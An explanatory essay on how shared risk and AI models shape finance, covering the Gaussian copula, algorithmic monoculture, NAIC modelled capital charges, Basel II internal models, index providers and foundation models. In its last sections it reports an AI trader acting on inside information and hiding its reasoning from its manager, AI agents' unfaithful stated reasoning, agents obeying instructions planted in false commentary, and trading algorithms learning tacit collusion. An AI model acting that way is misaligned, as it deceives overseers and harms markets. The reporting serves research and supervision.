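MacKenzie and Spears found that bankers did not trust the Gaussian copula blindly. Before the crisis, the researchers interviewed eight quants (financial modellers), five of whom gave an opinion of the formula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth partly defended it but accepted that it underestimated extreme events.

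The flaw was visible every day, because traders had to use a different correlation for each tranche to match market prices. Correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool, so one figure should match the prices of all its tranches.

Traders kept the formula partly because of how banks paid them. A CDO contract typically lasted five to ten years, and traders wanted the bank to count all the expected profit on the first day to increase their bonuses that year. Auditors were more willing to allow this if the bank valued the contract with the model everyone else used. Otherwise, the bank might count only a tenth of the profit each year on a ten-year deal, and most traders would have moved on before the end.

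A bank's risk controllers also used the copula to judge whether a trader had properly hedged a position, meaning offset its risks with other trades. A trader with a better model would have hedged differently and seemed reckless to them. The trader could even have lost money for years while everyone else kept pricing with the old formula. A service called Totem let banks compare their valuations with the market average each month, so an unusual model soon drew attention.

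J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version of the copula that became standard, but the bank itself adopted it only about a year later, because its competitors had. "Once everyone was using it, you have to use it as well," one contributor to the model told MacKenzie and Spears.

Many hedge funds had made similar bets on CDO tranches by May 2005, when Standard & Poor's downgraded General Motors and Ford to junk status. Some of the funds rushed to close their positions, and on some days standard models could not reproduce market prices at all. Despite this warning, banks kept using the copula model. They still used it after the 2008 crisis, with changed assumptions about how much lenders recover after a default.

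Users can know that a shared model is flawed and still be unable to abandon it alone. The traders who knew the formula best worked on desks that lost large sums, sometimes a billion dollars, but a global bank can survive a loss of that size. The losses that threatened whole banks arose mostly because rating agencies applied similar models in a simpler way to mortgage securities, and few buyers checked the assumptions.

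### Can a better model make everyone worse off?

In both cases, the model was badly wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can do harm even under ordinary conditions and when the shared model is more accurate than the ones it replaces.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but if both use the algorithm, they get identical rankings.

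Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. Under the Mallows model, one of the paper's two models of ranking error, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each extra wrong pair halves the probability of a private ranking, a private ranking puts the good candidate first 57 per cent of the time. Suppose the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time.

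| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both private | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One algorithm, one private | 46.2% with the algorithm, 43.2% without | 89.4% |
| Both algorithm | 43.7% | 87.4% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other ranks privately, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate from 44.2 to 46.2 per cent. If the other uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 43.2 to 43.7 per cent. So both adopt it, and both end up below the 44.2 per cent they had when both ranked privately. Two private rankings give the firms two separate chances to spot the good candidate. If they share an algorithm and it ranks that person last, both firms miss out.

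The effect is small and, in this example, appears only if the algorithm ranks the good candidate first about 59 to 62 per cent of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, sharing is better for everyone. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, sharing lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, it lowers each firm's average result only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a standard kind of ranking error for which sharing makes no difference, so a firm should always use the most accurate ranking available in that case.

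Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but many can buy the same share. If the three candidates are shares and each firm buys the one it ranks first, the algorithm raises each firm's chance of buying the good share from 57 to 60 per cent, even if both use it. However, their shared use also raises the chance that both are wrong from 18 to 40 per cent. The main danger for investors is therefore that they fail together. The hiring model fits better where an investment has room for only one buyer, such as the purchase of a whole company.

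### Testing the objections

Raghavan later took a more favourable view of sharing in a paper with the philosopher Brian Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They address the main objections to monoculture one at a time, mostly using hiring as their example.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms rank candidates. They are replying to the common criticism that a shared algorithm shuts some people out everywhere. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this result changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold.

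That exception matters in finance, because a bank may lend to any applicant whose estimated risk is low enough. Suppose ten lenders each reject a sound borrower 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent if they share a model. The reply is therefore weaker for lending than for hiring, unless the banks have already lent as much as they can.

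A single algorithm also gives everyone the same target to cheat, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that an applicant facing many algorithms can still choose one and learn to cheat it. They suggest averaging the algorithms' scores, so that a trick that works on one raises the average only slightly. Sellers of mortgage CDOs cheated in both ways, by tuning their products to a rating agency's model and by choosing the most generous agency.

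The objection that a shared model wastes information is stronger. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, with random errors in the firms' estimates of each candidate's quality. Separate estimates led to better hires than a single shared estimate of the same accuracy, but a shared estimate that averaged all the separate ones led to the best hires. In the example of the 100 firms with independent errors, averaging would reduce the variance of each firm's estimate from 1 to 0.01. But someone has to pay for the separate estimates, and firms have less reason to produce their own once the average is available.

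Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a firm can profit by finding good candidates that a shared algorithm overlooks, which limits the damage from the algorithm's mistakes. The Economist made the same argument about investors betting against BlackRock's view. In CDO trading, this incentive was not enough, because a trader with a better model could lose money before the rest of the market agreed.

They consider a lack of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. This happened more often when everyone shared one set of records than when separate groups kept their own.

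Shared credit models could have the same problem. If a few early loans to a new kind of business go badly, the model may rate all such businesses as risky. Nobody then lends to them, so there are no new repayment records to correct the rating. The problem is much smaller for listed shares, because investors can watch a share's price without owning it.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less troubling than its critics think. Their case is persuasive for hiring, where they measure the average quality of the people hired. It is less reassuring for finance, because an average does not include the extra damage when many firms fail or have to sell at the same time.

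### What diversity costs

Separate models also have disadvantages, one of which is that they can be less accurate. Suppose the 100 firms' own volatility estimates are typically wrong by 1 percentage point, and a shared estimate would typically be wrong by 0.5. The shared estimate's error has a variance of 0.25. If the firms' own errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of those errors has a variance of 0.505, so the shared model is more accurate even for the group as a whole. It is less accurate for the group only if the correlation is below about 0.24. The correlation may easily be higher than that among models that draw on the same historical data, and also among AI models from different companies.

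Each firm still gains from the shared model, because the variance of its own error falls from 1 to 0.25. A small pension fund that had to build its own model would probably get a worse one and pay more for it.

Separate models protect sound borrowers from a shared mistake, but they also give unsound borrowers more chances to be approved by mistake. Suppose each of the ten lenders wrongly approves an unsound borrower 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the borrower has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one willing lender. If they all use the same model, the chance is 20 per cent.

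### When safer banks fail together

Firms that follow the same sensible advice can become dangerously alike, even when their models are perfectly accurate. Wagner (2010) showed in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* that when banks spread their investments, each bank becomes less likely to fail, but the banks become more likely to fail together because they are exposed to the same risks.

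A hypothetical example has two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset is equally likely to lose any share of its value between 0 and 50 per cent, and a bank fails if it loses more than 40 per cent of its investments.

| How the banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each puts everything in a different asset | 20% | 4% |
| Each puts 75% in a different asset and 25% in the other | 10.7% | 5.3% |
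| Both put half in each asset | 8% | 8% |

The half-and-half split is the safest for each bank, but it makes them twice as likely to fail together as complete specialisation does. A joint failure can do much more harm than two separate ones, because no healthy bank is left to buy the failed banks' assets or lend to their customers. If one failure costs the economy $1 billion and a joint failure $10 billion, the expected costs are $720 million with specialisation, $640 million with the 75–25 split and $800 million with the half-and-half split. If a joint failure costs only $2 billion, the half-and-half split has the lowest expected cost.

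Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied larger groups of banks and assets in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much their investments differed. They suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways, as in the 75–25 split.

Neither bank has a reason to choose that split on its own. A risk platform that calculates each bank's VaR separately will show the lowest figure for the half-and-half split, because the calculation leaves out the other bank.

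## How shared models direct capital when markets are calm

A risk model can also move money when nobody is short of cash or has broken a limit. An insurer, for example, may give each manager a risk budget, which caps the VaR of their investments, or tell them to earn as much as they can on the capital that regulators require for each holding. If a new estimate makes a bond look safer, the bond uses less of the budget and the manager can buy more of it. The money then moves through ordinary purchases, often over months.

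### One budget, two bonds

Suppose a manager has $300 million and a limit of $2.33 million on one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level. The manager will buy either bond A or bond B and keep the rest in cash. Bond A pays 2.2 percentage points a year more than cash, and bond B pays 2.0 points more. The risk model estimates that both have a volatility of 0.5 per cent a day, so the manager can buy up to $200 million of either. The model's supplier then switches to a longer price history, and its volatility estimate for bond B falls to 0.4 per cent.

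| | Most the budget allows | Yearly income above cash |
|---|---|---|
| Bond A | $200m | $4.4m |
| Bond B, old estimate | $200m | $4.0m |
| Bond B, new estimate | $250m | $5.0m |

The manager used to prefer A and now prefers B, although neither bond has changed. If ten such managers use the model, $2 billion leaves A and $2.5 billion goes into B. B's issuer can then borrow more cheaply, while A's issuer has to pay more.

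If the new estimate is right, this is an improvement, because the old one kept money out of a safe investment. But if B's volatility is still 0.5 per cent, each manager's true VaR is $2.91 million, a quarter over budget, and no limit check will catch it. Steady buying may keep B's price calm for a while and make the mistaken estimate look correct.

### How a modelled loss became a capital charge

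The clearest real case comes from American insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, sorts bonds into six classes. Each class has a capital charge, the percentage of a bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts) that the insurer must hold as capital. Until 2009, a bond's credit rating determined its class.

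According to NAIC's *Structured Securities Project*, rating agencies cut nearly 70 per cent of the mortgage securities they had originally rated AAA to below investment grade. Because capital charges depended on ratings, life insurers' charges on mortgage securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion. The NAIC therefore stopped using ratings for these securities and bought loss estimates instead. The bond manager PIMCO modelled securities backed by home loans from the end of 2009, and BlackRock modelled those backed by commercial property from the end of 2010.

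Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how the new system turned an estimate into a charge. Suppose the supplier expects a security to lose 43 per cent of its principal. Its "intrinsic price" is then $57 per $100 of face value. An insurer that has already written the security down to $60 has a gap of $3, or 5 per cent of book value. The NAIC looks up that percentage in a table, which for life insurers ran as follows:

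| Gap as a share of book value | Class | Capital charge | Rating that once gave this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.85% | 1 | 0.4% | A or better |
| 0.85–2.95% | 2 | 1.3% | BBB |
| 2.95–7.3% | 3 | 4.6% | BB |
| 7.3–16.5% | 4 | 10% | B |
| 16.5–26.5% | 5 | 23% | CCC |
| Above 26.5% | 6 | 30% | D |

The insurer needs 4.6 per cent of $60, or $2.76. If the security had a CCC rating, the old system would have required $13.80. An insurer that carried the same security at $57 would have no gap and would need only 23 cents.

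Becker and colleagues object that capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses. In the example, the insurer has written off $40 and holds $2.76 of capital. The total of $42.76 is less than the expected loss of $43, so nothing is left for a worse outcome. This flaw arose because regulators chose to subtract past write-downs, and a perfect loss model would not have fixed it.

### What the insurers did next

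Insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities fell steeply. Becker and Opp calculated in 2013 that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities in 2012, and would have needed $19.36 billion under the old system. By 2015, according to Becker and colleagues, the requirement was about 92 per cent lower than ratings would have implied. The average charge on mortgage securities was by then lower than the charge on insurers' other bonds, although the mortgage securities had much worse ratings.

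The researchers tested whether the reform changed what insurers held, using records of American insurers' bond holdings from 2005 to 2015 and their sales from 2006. Corporate bonds and most other securities stayed on the old system, so they served as a comparison group. If the financial crisis had simply made insurers more willing to take risks, they should have kept more downgraded bonds of every kind.

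Insurers kept mainly the mortgage securities. The share of these holdings rated below BBB, or high-yield, averaged 2.6 per cent in the years before the reform. Downgrades pushed it to 22 per cent in 2009, and by 2015 it had reached 34 per cent. The high-yield share of insurers' other bonds stayed close to 5 per cent throughout. In 2015, mortgage securities made up only about 8 per cent of insurers' bond portfolios but 40 per cent of the high-yield bonds in them.

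Most of this came from insurers not selling. When a mortgage security lost its investment-grade rating, an insurer was 2.2 percentage points less likely to sell it after the reform than before. The average chance that an insurer sold some of a given holding in a given year was 12.8 per cent, so the drop was about a sixth of that.

The cutoffs in the table allow a sharper test. Two securities with gaps of 2.9 and 3.0 per cent are almost equally risky, but the second needs three and a half times as much capital. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security once it crossed one of the five cutoffs. Property and casualty insurers, which cover things like homes and cars, reacted at only one of them. This is strong evidence that life insurers responded to the charge as well as to the risk. The published version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), adds that financially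 constrained insurers were the most likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

The reform also affected new lending, though less. Insurers' share of newly issued high-yield mortgage securities rose by 4.6 percentage points more than their share of other new mortgage securities, and life insurers accounted for the whole increase. Few such securities were issued in those years, so the purchases increased the industry's risk only modestly.

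A sudden increase in charges during a crisis could have set off a round of forced sales. Becker and colleagues accept that the regulators' relief may have prevented this, but point out that it did not need to cover securities insurers had yet to buy.

The loss estimates don't look reckless either. They moved closely with market prices, with correlations of 0.82 for PIMCO's and 0.81 for BlackRock's. They were more optimistic than the market on average, with a mean intrinsic price of $86 against a market price of $81, partly because they ignored lost interest payments. Both suppliers also invested in bonds, but the researchers found no unusual pattern between the estimates and the suppliers' own holdings or trades.

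### The arrangement in 2026

In August 2015, the NAIC made BlackRock the only modeller for both kinds of mortgage security for three years, according to Insurance Asset Risk's *BlackRock given NAIC modelling role* (2015). The system is still running, but the NAIC web page with instructions for the end of 2025 lists a BlackRock methodology from 2017 and does not name the current supplier. The economic scenarios behind the 2025 estimates were the same as the year before.

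The supplier runs its own model, while NAIC staff choose the inputs and supervise the work, according to *Proposed Amendment to the Purposes and Procedures Manual*, a July 2026 memo by NAIC staff (Therriault, Perlman and Lee, 2026). Book value now matters only for older securities. Each newer one gets a single class based on its intrinsic price alone, whoever owns it. According to Clearwater Analytics' *VOSTF Updates from February 18 Meeting* (2021), NAIC staff had proposed this for securities issued since the start of 2013, after life insurers complained that sound bonds were landing in poor classes merely because the insurers had paid more than face value for them.

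The model still rates many securities as less risky than the agencies do. *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a review of 17,000 securities backed by home loans, about three-quarters of which kept the top class, with no expected loss. Among newer securities backed by jumbo mortgages (loans too large for the government-sponsored lenders to buy), the model projected no loss on about 72 per cent of those rated BBB. Ahmed, who works for a firm that invests insurers' money, calls the lower capital charges "a regulatory advantage for insurers".

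Commercial property will be a harder test of the estimates. *U.S. Insurers Report a 1% Increase in Commercial Mortgage-Backed Securities Holdings* (Wong and Lee, 2025) shows that insurers held $208 billion of commercial mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee at the end of 2024, with nearly 92 per cent of it in class 1. By July 2025, borrowers were behind on 9.6 per cent of the office loans in such securities. The classes may still be right, because insurers mostly own senior tranches, which lose money last.

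The NAIC also planned to extend modelling to collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are pools of loans to companies with low credit ratings. It adopted the plan in 2023 but postponed it several times. The American Academy of Actuaries then studied the question and recommended keeping ratings, with new capital charges. According to Therriault and colleagues, three NAIC committees had backed that recommendation by 8 July 2026, and a final vote was left for the summer meeting.

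Structured Credit Investor's *Risk-based capital modernisation a catalyst for insurance CLO allocations* cites research estimating that insurers bought roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the junior BBB CLO tranches issued in the first half of 2025. The researchers expected one proposed set of modelled capital charges to stifle that demand and steer insurers towards senior tranches.

### Banks that set their own charges

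A firm that uses an outside model at least can't choose the answer that suits it. German banks had more freedom. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II let them either keep broadly fixed capital charges or use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, with lower estimates reducing the charge.

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies that each have a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. Under the Basel II formula, with its standard assumptions about recoveries and the length of loans, the bank needs about €9.2 million of capital. If its model instead estimates the chance at 1 per cent, the bank needs about €7.4 million. The €9.2 million would then support €124 million of equally risky loans.

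Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test whether this happened. Banks that adopted models moved their loans over in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems within the same bank. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the regulatory models estimated.

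The reform lowered capital charges for large banks, which were more likely to adopt models, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks. A related study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found that the banks with models also adjusted their lending more closely to each borrower's estimated default risk. The reform was meant to tie lending to risk in this way, but that works well only if banks estimate the risk honestly.

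These banks did not share a model, so the German evidence concerns the influence of a capital charge rather than the effects of a shared model. It also complicates the case for using a variety of models. If every insurer had modelled its own mortgage securities after 2009, their errors might have differed more, but each insurer would have had the same reason to underestimate risk.

### Staying close to the benchmark

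Funds that limit their risk relative to a benchmark index usually measure that risk by tracking error, the volatility of the gap between their return and the index's. A manager with a low limit has to own most of the index's shares, including some they would rather avoid.

Suppose a company makes up 5 per cent of the index, and its return relative to the index has a volatility of 30 per cent a year. A manager who owns none of it and otherwise copies the index has a tracking error of about 1.6 per cent. A limit of 2 per cent allows this but leaves little room for other bets. If the company grows to 7 per cent of the index, owning none of it produces a tracking error of about 2.3 per cent. The manager must now buy some shares, even if the manager had avoided them because they had become too expensive.

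Index providers therefore influence active funds as well as the index funds that copy their indices. *Steering Capital* (Petry, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2021) argues that this gives them a growing private authority over where investment goes. MSCI, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell dominate the business. They have to decide which countries count as emerging markets and which companies qualify, even though their rules look technical. MSCI declined three years running to add mainland Chinese shares to its emerging-markets index, citing obstacles for foreign investors, before agreeing in June 2017. Funds that followed the index then had to buy the shares, regardless of their managers' views on China.

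Raddatz, Schmukler and Williams (2017) measured the effect in *International Asset Allocations and Capital Flows*, using monthly data on mutual funds from 1996 to 2014. Benchmark weights explained around 70 per cent of how the funds divided their money between countries. That figure overstates the indices' influence, because a large market would attract a lot of money without any index. But funds also moved money when a provider changed an index for reasons unrelated to a country's prospects, which is better evidence of that influence. They did so mostly when the change took effect rather than when the provider announced it.

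MSCI sells both indexes and risk models, and the two work together. The index defines the position that counts as zero risk, and the model measures how far a portfolio is from that position.

### Risk scores for private savers

Tools built for institutions now also reach people with ordinary savings. BlackRock sells a version of its platform, Aladdin Wealth, to banks and financial advisers. UBS's American wealth business signed up in 2017, and Morgan Stanley followed. An adviser can use it to measure the risk of a client's portfolio, compare it with the risk the client has agreed to take, and show how the portfolio might fare in a crisis. If a new estimate raises the risk of a popular fund, thousands of portfolios may move outside their agreed range at once, giving each adviser a reason to suggest other investments.

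No published study appears to have measured how Aladdin Wealth changes what clients own, but research on financial advice in general suggests that the effect could be large. *Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found that, among Canadian households, the identity of a client's adviser explained much more about the risk of the client's portfolio than the client's age, risk tolerance and other characteristics did. Advisers tended to recommend what they held themselves. A shared tool could therefore give clients portfolios that suit them better, but by removing differences between advisers it could also make those portfolios more likely to move together.

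In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a real tool that suggested portfolios to customers of an Indian stockbroker. The tool left customers who had owned only a few stocks with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better results. Those who already owned more than ten stocks traded more but did no better on average.

BlackRock has an interest in this business that a pure software company would not, because it also sells funds to the same advisers. Even entirely fair risk estimates could influence sales of its own products and its competitors'.

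### Every rule steers

Any rule for allocating capital favours some investments over others. Basel I, the predecessor of Basel II, set the same capital charge for almost all company loans, whether the borrower was very safe or shaky. A Cato Institute brief points out that this penalised banks for holding safe assets. Ratings also steer money. Agencies give some ratings only to the investors in a security, and insurers' filings of these private ratings rose from 1,961 in 2022 to 12,269 in 2025, according to NAIC's *Investment Designation Analysis (E) Working Group* (2026).

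The reply is right, and it means that neutrality cannot be the standard for judging risk models. The public system already relied on private judgement before the NAIC's change, which replaced the opinions of several private rating agencies with those of one private modeller. This ended the shopping for generous ratings, because the regulators now chose the modeller. It also meant that if the modeller underestimated the losses on office buildings, every insurer in the country would hold too little capital against them.

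A proprietary model differs from a public rule mainly in how it changes. Before the NAIC amends its manual, its staff publish the proposed wording, insurers have about 30 days to comment, and named officials vote in an open meeting. A supplier can revise its model without any of these steps. The NAIC reduces the problem by choosing the scenarios itself and publishing them. Nobody does the same for the risk estimates that a fund manager or financial adviser gets from a commercial platform, although the supplier may explain major revisions to its customers.

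The effects of such a revision are also hard to notice. AXA Rosenberg's clients complained because their returns were poor, but a bond whose risk a model understates usually pays its interest on time for years. During those years, the model's users earn more than cautious investors who avoided the bond, and who then have to explain their lower returns.

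## What changes when firms share the same AI models

Revising a supplier's risk model changes one set of estimates, but a general-purpose AI model can affect far more of a firm's work, because the same model may summarise the morning's news, assess a borrower and place an order. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned about shared AI models in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), two years before ChatGPT appeared. They argued that models trained on the same data would tend to make similar predictions, so wide use of them could increase herding.

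The European Central Bank (ECB) later published a more conditional warning. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that a supplier's failure could become a problem for the whole financial system if firms used AI widely and bought it from a few companies. Wide use might also lead firms to trade alike. The ECB described adoption by European financial companies at the time as "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024).

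### How far AI has spread in finance

By the autumn of 2026, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, which produces text, code or images. ECB president Christine Lagarde gave that figure in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Most of these uses involve little autonomy. In a survey that year, only 5 per cent of asset managers said they gave AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades.

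These two figures measure different things. A bank counts as a user even if its staff only use a chatbot to draft emails, which poses no threat to markets. The 5 per cent figure is closer to what Gensler and Bailey feared, though it doesn't show how much money those managers look after.

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, an ECB paper of November 2026, reports that banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It also found that firms may face a common risk even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model to screen borrowers and another uses the same model to look for fraud, an outage stops both.

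Private investors use AI too. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62 per cent of 938 American investors used AI tools for investment decisions. The supply of AI is also concentrated. One provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and in late 2025 three providers received 88 per cent of business spending on access to AI models. Both conditions in the 2024 warning therefore look largely met, although these market shares cover all customers, not just financial firms.

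BlackRock has also added generative AI to Aladdin. An assistant called Aladdin Copilot answers users' questions in ordinary language, and a tool in Aladdin Wealth drafts commentary on a client's portfolio for the adviser. The factor model still produces the VaR figure. But a manager who asks the assistant why risk rose overnight may look only at its explanation, and managers at other firms may be getting much the same one.

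### A different kind of shared part

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different applications. Unlike a risk model, it can interpret a central bank's statement or a company's annual report. Firms that use the same risk model share an estimate of how much a bond's price moves. If they also use the same foundation model, they may share an interpretation of whether the news is good.

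Suppose an insurer and a pension fund use rival platforms with different risk models. They also buy news summaries from different companies, but both companies use the same foundation model. When the central bank issues an ambiguous statement, both summaries describe it as a sign of higher interest rates, and both investors sell long-dated bonds that morning. A supervisor who listed the investors' direct suppliers would find four separate companies and miss the model they have in common.

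A foundation model can also give reasons for its output, which should make it easier to question than a bare VaR figure, but only if those are the real reasons. Kohli cites research that found that the reasoning of AI trading agents was not a reliable account of what they did. Lagarde described an experiment in which an AI model, playing a trader, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager.

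Some firms let the model act as well as advise. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news and uses another company's AI model to turn the text into numbers. If that company upgrades its model, the fund's returns may change without setting off any alarm, because every part of the system still works. AXA Rosenberg's conversion error, by contrast, was in the firm's own code, where an employee could find it.

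### What seven models did in 64 situations

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests whether different AI models respond alike. Jillian Ross and four colleagues, including Andrew Lo, who also co-wrote the study of August 2007, gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. The situations varied in how far the price was from the asset's value, which way it had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. Each model answered five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

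Any competent trader buys an asset priced at $100 that is worth $120, so two models both buying it is little evidence that they are alike. The researchers therefore estimated how each model usually responds to such a gap between price and value, and studied the remainder, which is the difference between its actual trade and its usual one. If a model normally buys ten units when the gap is $20 but buys only six when analysts are gloomy, the remainder is minus four. If another model also buys less than its own usual amount in that situation, their remainders move together.

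The remainders were more closely correlated when both models in a pair were more capable, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Depending on the test, capability and a shared provider together explained 48 or 58 per cent of the differences in correlation between pairs. Capability was a strong predictor, while sharing a provider had no significant effect. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below about 0.010 because their remainders were correlated. Averaging 100 firms' related errors helps little for the same reason.

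If better models are more alike, a firm that switches to a rival supplier's best model may gain little independence. But the evidence on how much the provider matters is thin. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but only seven were in the test. Only three of the 21 pairs can therefore have shared a provider, too few to show anything but a large effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they are less informative than 21 separate observations, and none of the seven was among the strongest models available in late 2026.

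The remainder is not necessarily a mistake, either. Buying less of a volatile asset is often sensible, and better models may agree more because they account for more of the relevant facts. To find out whether agreement is harmful, the researchers had to put the models in a market.

### Good prices from sound information, bad prices from false

Their simulated market had one asset, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were AI agents and the rest bought and sold at random. After each round the price changed by

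δ × (units bought − units sold) ÷ number of traders

where δ is larger in a market where orders move prices more. The agents could see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a rough estimate of the asset's true value. In each run they all used the same model, one of three from Anthropic and Google.

The more AI agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI agents trading, the average gap between the two was $1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to a gap. Agreement among the agents helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

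The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was ordinary and mixed, all the agents' orders still moved the price towards the true value. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. An agent that believed this would value a $120 asset at $92 to $96 and sell it at $100. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the error random traders produced on their own. Only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price the right way, compared with 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 per cent for Gemini.

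The false commentary misled the agents and included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily they followed instructions in the text they read. That readiness is a real weakness, because anyone can publish text, but a rumour in a real market would come with denials and conflicting reports. The researchers ran each version of this test only three times, and each version of the earlier market test five times. Real markets also contain people who profit from correcting prices, whereas the only other traders here acted at random.

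The experiments support the claim about shared information better than the claim in the paper's title. Three models are too few to show that more capable models make a market riskier, and none of the runs combined models from different companies.

### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

A Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), seems to suggest the opposite. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory herding experiments, using AI models in place of people. In such experiments, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did and decides whether to buy or sell. The AI agents relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than the human participants had. They could still be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do it.

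The two results are compatible because they concern different causes of herding. Hansen and Lee tested imitation among agents with different information. In the false-commentary test, every agent read the same text, so they could make the same trade without copying one another.

Ignoring the crowd protects traders who have separate information, but not those who all read the same report and interpret it the same way. Similarly, if ten lenders share a model that wrongly rejects a sound borrower, all ten will turn that borrower away.

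Financial firms probably fall between these extremes. They all read the same news agency reports, company accounts and official statistics, but each also has its own research and client information. An AI model would make firms trade less alike if it gave more weight to what only its user knows, and more alike if it mainly summarised public news.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also learn to act together because it is profitable. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that had private information and learned by trial and error which orders made the most money. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, these algorithms learned to earn more than they would in open competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. They could do this by trading cautiously until a large price move showed that one of them had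 traded aggressively. The others then traded aggressively too, which removed the reward for doing so. Algorithms could also become too cautious by accident, when they tried aggressive trading, had bad luck and dropped it too soon. In both cases they made too little use of their private information, so prices contained less information and the asset became harder to trade. These programs were much simpler than foundation models, so the result shows that learning can produce collusion, but not how often the AI products that firms buy would learn to collude.

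### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli's October 2026 simulation, mentioned earlier, comes closest to modelling a risk platform. Each client has an AI adviser that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks their risk every day and trades. Half the advisers cut their holdings when volatility rises. Three in ten halve their holdings after a 15 per cent loss and buy back once the client has recovered half the loss. The simulated share prices combine real returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022 with the effect of the advisers' own trades.

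Kohli first works out how many independent opinions the advisers represent. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the part of an adviser's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, set at 0.4, and ρ is the correlation between different companies' models, set at 0.48. H is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider, which is 0.66 at the chatbot market shares of September 2026. The formula then gives 2.0, so millions of advisers have about as many independent opinions as two people. If clients were spread over a vast number of providers, H would fall almost to zero, but the result would rise only to 3.5.

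The 0.48 figure comes from the seven-model experiment, where the variance that averaging could not remove was about half that of a single model. Kohli's result therefore doesn't independently confirm that experiment, and the same doubts apply to it.

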